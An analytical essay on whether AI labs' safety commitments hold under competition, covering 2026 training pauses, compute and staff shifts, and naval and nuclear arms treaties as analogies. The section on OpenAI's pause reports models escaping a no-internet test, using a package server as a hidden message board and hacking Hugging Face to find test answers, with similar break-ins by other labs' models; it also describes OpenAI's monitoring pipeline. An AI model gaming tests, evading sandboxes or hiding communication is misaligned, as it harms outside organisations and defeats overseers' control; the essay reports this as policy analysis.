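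At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by about the end of 2025. All twelve are signatories, so at least 60 percent of the 20 had published a framework, though some were late. This count shows little about how strong the frameworks are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's latest version, found that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

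### What rivals copied

Anthropic hoped that its RSP would start a "race to the top", in which labs imitate each other's good practices. Something like this happened with the policy's basic design. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework within about three months of the first RSP, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, eight months after the RSP. Some companies also adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's.

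Copying does not prove that labs were competing for staff or customers, which is how Amodei says the race works. OpenAI credits METR, not Anthropic, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. The Seoul promise then gave companies a deadline, and governments began to write similar requirements into law. These pressures could have produced the same documents without any competition for staff or customers.

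People did sometimes move for that reason. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024. If the race to the top worked as described, losing them should have pushed OpenAI to offer safety researchers more. OpenAI announced no new compute pledge to replace the old one, although it has kept hiring safety researchers. Such departures may also have contributed to some of its later spending on monitoring.

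Most of the parts that lasted either demanded little of companies or became law. Frontier developers still publish safety frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require them to, so they can't simply stop, whatever their rivals do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

The firmer limits have not lasted as well. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced that limit with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of internal safety leaders advises on this judgment, and executives decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, describes the new structure as more sensible, and better on the dangers of misaligned models used inside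 the company, but not much of a commitment.

Exit clauses, which make a company's restraint depend partly on that of its rivals, seem to have spread as well. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals act recklessly in October 2024. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause in April. The labs may have reached the idea separately, since all three face the same problem.

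Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 would give other companies an excuse to weaken their promises, but hoped those companies would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### When the danger looks different later

A lab can also drop a precaution because it has changed its mind about the danger. In 2019 Altman warned against releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and a few years later OpenAI gave away far more capable models. The Decoder reports that Altman defends changing commitments by saying that the field changes extremely quickly. The change was reasonable for GPT-2, since the model turned out to be harmless by later standards.

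Anthropic made a similar correction in 2024. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once models showed an early ability to copy themselves and survive on their own. After a year, Anthropic concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It could correct the mistake because the policy could be revised. But a lab under pressure has a strong incentive to conclude that a danger was exaggerated, and outsiders usually see only the new rule.

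An older dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate competition from other causes. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing and help if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first. According to a New Yorker account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered that a deal with Microsoft would let Microsoft block any merger, which undercut the promise. In that account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. Competition played a part, because OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money to keep up in an expensive race, but so did a breakdown of trust between the two executives.

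Anthropic and OpenAI were racing in the same market, so competition alone can't easily explain why Anthropic delivered its ASL-3 safeguards while OpenAI, by nearly all accounts, didn't deliver the 20 percent of compute it had pledged. Anthropic had specified which dangerous ability would trigger the safeguards and what it would have to build, and it had the means to do the work. OpenAI had promised a large amount of its scarcest resource without saying who would get it or when. Anthropic's promise to pause was also fairly clear, but keeping it could have meant losing its place at the frontier.

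## The pauses and staff transfers of August to December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But by the end of November it had postponed its next big training run, and OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Both companies also moved staff to safety and security work. They did this without a common rule and while Google and Meta kept training, so these months are a better test than the earlier pledges of whether such a shift can survive competition.

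### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that AI agents got around this by exploiting a server for software packages, which they also used as a message board. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

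On August 7 OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It announced its response to both problems on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

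The largest run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI restarted it two days later under new security requirements but held back some smaller experimental runs. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built the model with more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run so far.

Pausing a training run does not by itself move compute to safety. The chips can stand idle, serve customers or run other experiments, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcements what it did with them. Research continued. In August, OpenAI reports, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. The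 August peak in experiments may partly reflect researchers replacing a few large experiments with many small ones, so it doesn't measure how much compute the pause saved.

### How much compute OpenAI moved

OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more than the pause, because it uses resources all the time. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

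Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute it covers, not to all of OpenAI's internal inference. If the monitored work made up a quarter of that inference, for example, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. The figure is also unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI promised in 2023. OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web.

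If the 20 percent overhead applied to all of OpenAI's capability research, a fixed number of chips would do about 17 percent less of it, and by Greenblatt's formula progress would slow by about 8 percent. The real slowdown must be smaller, since the monitoring covers only some of the work. If OpenAI's compute is still tripling every year, as it was in 2025, two months of growth would make up for the overhead.

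Reports have put the compute that OpenAI shifted to safety at 5 to 10 percent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety, but OpenAI's own posts from August and September contain no such percentage. Outsiders therefore can't check what the 5 to 10 percent is a share of, or whether it includes the monitoring.

If 5 to 10 percent of research compute moved from capability to safety, capability progress would slow by only about 2 to 5 percent. But at a lab that started from Anthropic's 6 percent, the safety share would rise to between 11 and 16 percent.

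OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but it gave no number and did not specify which teams they came from.

### Anthropic's quieter pause

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

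On September 1, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. On July 30, it had revealed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then went several weeks without training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Most of this training had resumed by September, but some environments remained off until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitoring.

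Part of this pause probably overlapped with Anthropic's statement that it saw no need for one. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic halted only some environments. But anyone who relied on its public position in mid-August, including rivals deciding whether to pause too, would have wrongly thought that OpenAI was slowing down alone.

### The delay of at least six weeks

Amodei announced Anthropic's larger step on November 30, in his second essay on pacing. The company delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and security, not to any incident, and promised to extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

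UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also postponed some model launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

The essay also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research intended to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would make the wait longer.

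How much this slows Anthropic depends on how much better each new model is than the last, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. Anthropic released major models on September 22 and November 9, seven weeks apart. If it finished a new frontier model every seven weeks, the rule would apply for two weeks out of every seven.

### Who moved, and from where

Press reports on Anthropic's transfers mention 150 people, "dozens" and more than 100, because they describe different groups.

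- About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, starting in April.
- Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November.
- More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, were moving to the same kinds of work at that point.

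Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the clearest account of the last two groups. Together they total at least about 125 people. Adding the 150 engineers to that total would be a mistake, because Anthropic let each reassigned team return to its old job once it met certain security goals, and some may have gone back by November.

This transfer is large for the field. The new group is about as big as Anthropic's full-time safety staff, which Glass.ai counted at 119 in March. However, some of the new group will do ordinary computer security, which Glass.ai may have left out of its count.

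Which teams people left matters as much as how many moved. In the spring transfer, product teams lost engineers and stopped developing new features, so much of the burden fell on customers. The later groups came mainly from teams that make models more capable, so their moves shifted talent from capabilities to safety. Even so, capability research will shrink only if Anthropic doesn't fill their old jobs with new hires.

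The spring transfer also began three months before Anthropic disclosed the July incidents that pushed both labs into pausing, so those incidents can't have prompted it.

### What the rivals did

Neither lab stopped releasing models, and Google released several. This table lists the steps toward restraint alongside the model releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, gives the dates of Anthropic's releases, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the date of OpenAI's halted rollout.

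| Date in 2026 | Holding back | Moving ahead |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces its two-week pause | |
| August 28 | | OpenAI restarts its largest reinforcement learning run |
| September 1 | Anthropic discloses its own pause | |
| September 3 | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 22 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raise safety concerns | |
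| October 28 | | Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November 9 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 18 | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its delay and waiting period | |

Meta kept expanding. Fortune reported in October that it planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in the week of OpenAI's announcement. But a company can't arrange spending on that scale in a few days, so Meta's plans are poor evidence that it sped up because OpenAI had paused. Google's releases are also poor evidence of a response to the pause, because they must have been in preparation for months.

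In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, and in September Google reported that Gemini had done the same to three companies in May. After similar accidents, all four developers had reason to be cautious, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pausing training.

The pauses don't seem to have made either lab fall behind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in October, but it ranked Neon, which came out in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits the earlier calculation that a small shift sets a lab back by very little. The rankings are weaker evidence about the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, because a model whose pretraining begins in January won't reach customers for some time.

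The autumn's events fit the baseline of Gan's model, in which rivals barely react when one lab holds back slightly. They are also consistent with rivals never having taken the pauses into account, and the public information about Google's and Meta's decisions is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### A lab moving twice as fast

Anthropic's models were improving faster while it was shifting staff. METR's researchers, who worked with the company's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29, estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches reports that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

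If Anthropic stopped all capability research for six weeks and then worked at double its old pace for the rest of the year, its average pace for the year would still be about 1.8 times the old one. With a speedup at the bottom of METR's range, the average would be about 1.15 times the old pace. The actual delay affects one training run while smaller research continues, so the slowdown should be milder than in this example.

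Amodei answers that six weeks is substantial when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both points can be right. In a close race, a delay can make a company lose its lead but barely slow progress at the frontier, because another company takes the lead.

Judging from Gan's numbers, a six-week delay would also do little harm to the lab that pauses. In Gan's model, a six-week head start multiplies a rival's odds against the delayed lab by about 1.11. If three labs were evenly matched, the delayed lab's chance of winning would fall from 33 to 31 percent. Both figures depend on a contest strength that Gan did not measure.

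METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions and measurable results. Tech Trenches, written by a daily user of Anthropic's coding tools, reports that several of the models released in the same period were worse in practice. A model could easily score better on benchmarks and still be a worse product, and METR's result applies only to the benchmark scores.

Anthropic was also buying far more compute. It expects all the capacity under its agreements with SpaceXAI to be available in December and to cost about $3.1 billion a month from then on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for all of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, some of which may already have gone to SpaceXAI. A run that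 starts in January may therefore have many more chips than one that started in November, which would make up for some of the delay.

### What investors knew

On October 26, Anthropic registered for its stock market listing. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its model weights against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. The delay is very probably the one that Amodei presented five weeks later as a safety measure.

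The warning only weakly supports the four-premise argument. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because they can face lawsuits over any they omit. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who says such long lists are common.

Other parts of the prospectus fit the argument better. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading, finds that the company still left pacing to industry-wide coordination, as in Amodei's first essay. It also finds that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. The 14-day wait holds back that work. Anthropic was willing to wait two weeks on its own, slightly more than thezvi's reading would have suggested.

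Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise followed a pause, but it does not by itself show that investors reward safety. In August Heath had expected a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused.

The jump is hard to interpret, though. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The shares had risen only about 7 percent that morning, when the delay made headlines. Investors could also read about the delay in October, so its cost should already have affected the price at which the shares first sold. One day's trading can show at most that a delay of this size did not frighten shareholders away.

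Shareholders also have little power to reverse it. According to thezvi's reading, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering raised another $81 billion. A company with this much money and such secure leadership can sustain such a move for six weeks more easily than most, so its example is limited evidence about other labs.

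### Why they held back

Part of this shift also served OpenAI's and Anthropic's own interests. Better security protects a lab as well as the public. A lab whose model weights are stolen loses a very expensive asset, and one whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and angry customers. This part of the shift has the best chance of lasting, because a lab would want it even if it cared only about profit.

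Staff mattered too. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left before the pause, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. More than a thousand employees of the leading labs had also just signed the petition for a way to slow AI development. This partly supports Amodei's view that competition for staff can push labs toward safety, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding factor in the pause.

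The two labs may have been competing over reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that each wanted to seem more attentive to safety than the other without slowing down so much that customers left. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches goes further, noting how often Anthropic's warnings have come close to a product launch or fundraising event, but acknowledges that it has no proof the timing was deliberate.

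The same author's more basic objection is that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the date entirely, because a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences. But the prospectus can't show whether the run would have started in November, or whether technical problems or a chip shortage would have delayed it anyway.

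OpenAI's measures are a little easier to assess, because the company published the date it restarted its largest run. Its pauses were short, but the requirements it introduced with them lasted longer. After restarting the run, OpenAI still required monitoring for its more capable models during reinforcement learning with tools, and it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra. By September, the measures built into routine work were still in place after a major launch, though one launch by the company is a much easier test than a year of falling behind Google.

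### What would settle it

Four months is too short to show that a shift lasts, and some of Anthropic's transfers had hardly begun by December. Collecting the data in this table again in 2027 would show much more.

| Question | Data needed | Result that would count in favor of a lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Was the training run really late? | Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision, and the actual start date | The run starts at least six weeks after the date first planned |
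| Did compute move? | The safety share of research compute at both labs, with an unchanged definition | Anthropic's share stays well above the 6 percent of July 2026 |
| Did people stay? | The current jobs of the transferred staff, and new hiring for capability research | Most are still in safety work after a year, and new hires haven't simply replaced them |
| Does the 14-day wait work? | Logs of every job that used a new model in its first two weeks | No capability research appears in them |
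| Did the frontier slow? | METR's estimate, repeated at every leading lab | Progress slows at the labs as a group |

If Anthropic moves 125 people to safety and then hires 125 new capability researchers, its safety teams grow but the race does not slow. Similarly, the amount of compute used for capability research can keep growing even as safety's share of the total rises.

Evaluators inside the labs could collect most of this data without publishing trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't yet received the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects can confirm that training stopped on a certain day, but may not be able to find out what the chips were used for instead.

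## Arms treaties: where competition went after weapons were capped

A lab that postpones a big training run can use the chips for other work. Governments had a similar problem when they tried to slow arms races. They would agree to limit the weapon that worried them most, then compete harder in weapons they hadn't limited. This shift of competition from a limited quantity to an unlimited one is called substitution.

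Arms treaties are also useful evidence because the main rivals accepted the limits together. In Gan's race model, a rule that binds every lab works far better than restraint by one lab. The twentieth-century naval and nuclear treaties were real examples of such rules, though they had gaps and allowed countries to withdraw.

### The battleship treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all adding to their battleship fleets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to stop the race. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and similar warships above 10,000 tons or with guns wider than 8 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The American, British and Japanese caps were in the ratio 5:5:3.

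The last column of this table comes from a later treaty, which the countries signed in London in 1930. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces its text.

| Navy | Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | All cruisers, 1922 | All cruisers, 1930 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No ceiling | 323,500 |
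| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | No ceiling | 339,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No ceiling | 208,850 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The Washington treaty named the capital ships each navy could keep: 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. These three countries had to dispose of all their others, including unfinished ones, except for two that the United States could complete. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to remove the guns and ammunition, and either the side armor or the engines. Within 18 months they had to sink the ships or break them up, though each navy could keep one as a target. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total disposal for all five treaty countries at more than 1.6 million tons, nearly as much as their new ceilings combined.

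The five countries also agreed not to start any new battleships until November 1931, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two, for example, and France and Italy could begin replacing old ships in 1927.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started and finished a ship and how big it was. This was probably enough for battleships, because they take years to build and are hard to hide.

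### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number a country could build. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, attributes this to Britain, which thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire. That was far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute became so heated that the delegates gave up on limiting the total. Seventy cruisers of the largest legal size would have totaled 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's total limit for battleships.

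Admirals then rushed to build cruisers just under the size limit, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The delegates had meant 10,000 tons as a maximum, but it soon became the standard size. *Treaty Cruiser*, an online history of these ships, concludes that the treaty curbed the race in battleships and inadvertently started one in cruisers.

Britain had asked for this gap, but it suffered as a result. Weapons and Warfare, another history site, explains that the new cruisers were so large that Britain couldn't afford as many as it needed. Britain went to the next two conferences hoping to lower the size limit.

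Some of the competition moved to aircraft carriers, although the treaty capped those too. It let each country convert two ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the United States finished two half-built battlecruisers this way, the Lexington and the Saratoga. Carriers were so new in 1922 that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental. Twenty years later they mattered more in the Pacific war than battleships, which the treaty had limited most strictly.

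In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit smaller warships. The Americans wanted to extend the Washington ratios to them, while the British wanted many smaller cruisers. Japan's navy wanted more than the 60 percent ratio the Washington treaty had given it, because its planners had calculated that it needed 70 percent of an enemy's strength to win in home waters. Naval Gazing (2019) reports that the American and British delegations mostly talked past each other and that the conference ended without an agreement.

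### London, 1930, and the way out

The London conference succeeded three years later, mainly, according to Naval Gazing, because nobody wanted to repeat Geneva and the collapse of the world economy had left governments short of money. The five countries extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936, again with exceptions for France and Italy. The other three agreed to dispose of nine more battleships, although each could keep one, mostly disarmed, for training. They also accepted the first ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

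Japan got most of what it had asked for. Its combined ceiling for these smaller ships was 69.8 percent of the American total, although it got only 60 percent in cruisers with the largest guns.

The negotiators closed some gaps in the limits and opened others. The Washington treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan was building one, the Ryūjō. The London treaty counted carriers of any size, but it also put cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less in their own class, with no separate limit on their size. The United States then built ships such as the Brooklyn, which was about as big as a heavy cruiser but carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

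France and Italy did not accept the new ceilings, so the other three added an escalator clause. If one of them judged that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could exceed its own ceilings after telling the other two how much it would build and why. The other two could then increase theirs proportionately. American officials never settled whether another country's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to heavy ones.

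OpenAI's 2025 clause on reckless rivals has a similar purpose, but the naval clause was more specific. Under it, a country had to state the size of its increase in advance, and the rest of the treaty stayed in force.

The clause could not help when the country that wanted more ships was a party to the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and on January 15, 1936, its delegates walked out of talks on a replacement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, hardly anyone was alarmed, because American and British leaders were confident of winning a new race. The historian Stephen Pelz later dated the start of that race to the failure of these talks. The remaining powers signed a weaker treaty, but they soon raised its limit on battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, according to Navy General Board, a warship site. By then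 all the major navies were designing or building new battleships.

The battleship limits therefore held for almost 15 years. The three largest navies built very few battleships in that time and scrapped dozens. The savings are harder to determine because the navies spent some of the money on cruisers.

### More warheads on the same missiles

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear weapons. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* summarizes one of them, the Interim Agreement, as a five-year freeze on the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for long-range missiles. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the freeze as a holding action to limit competition while the two countries kept negotiating. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and was building no more, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service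 or under construction. Either country could add submarine launchers, up to a limit, if it dismantled older launchers.

The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. A new technology, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), let one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the talks began about a year late, in 1969, and during the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The negotiators left MIRVs unrestricted, and the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the freeze.

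Russian Life (2007) notes that the United States had added no missiles since 1967. The table shows how many separate targets those missiles could hit before and after the United States deployed MIRVs, warheads that share a missile but can be aimed at different targets. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each, and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten each.

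| American missiles | Number of missiles | Targets in 1969 | Targets in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | about 5,120 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,270 |

The number of targets the missiles could hit more than quadrupled, even though the number of missiles stayed the same. The Soviet Union later deployed MIRVs too, so the American lead didn't last, and both countries ended up facing far more warheads.

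Negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could count them but couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The United States was also reluctant to give up a technology in which it was ahead.

The second treaty, SALT II, took seven years to negotiate and was meant to close the gap. It would have limited each country to 1,320 missiles and bombers of the kinds that carried multiple warheads or cruise missiles. President Carter signed it in June 1979, but in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it.

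The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, lasted much longer. It severely limited defenses against missiles, and both countries stayed in it until the United States withdrew in 2002. It was easier to keep because neither country was giving up much. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow, and the United States had planned 12 sites but was building only two. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, lists the complaints officials expected from critics, including that the treaty left America with a "useless Washington defense that no one wants".

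The ABM Treaty also weakened one of the best reasons for adding warheads, since each side needed fewer of them if the other had almost no defenses. Even so, competition moved to MIRVs, and the number of warheads grew after 1972.

### A ban on a whole class of missile

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, which was simpler than capping their number. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes this as eliminating an entire category of missiles.

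A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile proves a breach and inspectors don't need an accurate count. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, watched the destruction of missiles and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, had no inspectors.

Even so, both countries could still deploy missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft in place of the banned ones, and the ban did not apply to China or other countries.

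The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither country still had inspectors who could settle the matter. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and later that month tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. Congressional Research Service (2026) groups this withdrawal with the one from the ABM Treaty because in both cases the American government had decided that the agreement no longer served the national interest.

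### After New START

The last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons expired with New START on February 5, 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) counts the treaty, signed in 2010, as the eighth such agreement since 1972. It dealt with the gap in the 1972 freeze by limiting warheads as well as launchers. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have no more than 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The cap on total launchers made it harder to keep spares ready for a sudden expansion.

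Warhead limits need close inspection. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications under New START. The treaty still counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Verification failed while the limits were still in force. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia promised to stay within the limits anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department found no large-scale breach, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Without inspectors,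 the department had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia was still observing the limits and would continue as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). This promise resembles the copying strategy in the race experiments. Copying is harder to sustain with warheads because neither country can now easily see what the other is doing.

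The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, submarines many months, and some silos years.

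We can't tell from the available counts whether this has begun. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that Russia had an estimated 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, just before New START expired, up from 1,588 in 2022. The estimate for the United States was unchanged at about 1,770. These estimates include bomber weapons that New START barely counted, so a figure above the treaty's limit of 1,550 doesn't by itself indicate a breach.

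American officials objected to extending the treaty largely because it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's arsenal, which has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. Trump also accused Russia of violating the treaty "grossly", in a statement that *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes in defending the decision not to extend it. China replies that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should cut them first.

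In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding.

### Did the treaties change anything?

The treaties may only have recorded what governments already wanted. American Foreign Relations attributes the Washington treaty to a temporary settlement of differences between the United States, Britain and Japan, especially over China, and to a shared wish to spend less. A U.S. Navy history describes how American voters had already turned against President Wilson's plan for more than 50 new warships. The United States may therefore have given up ships that Congress would never have paid for. In 1972 the United States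 froze its number of launchers, which it had stopped increasing five years earlier. When a government changed its mind, as Japan did in the 1930s and the United States did in 2002 and 2019, the treaty could not stop it from leaving.

The other reading is that the treaties changed what countries built, and the cruisers are good evidence for it. If governments had been building what they wanted, their new cruisers would have come in many sizes instead of clustering just under 10,000 tons. According to the publisher's description of *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books), the treaty led to many ingenious attempts to get the most power out of ships within its limits, which navies would make only if those limits constrained them.

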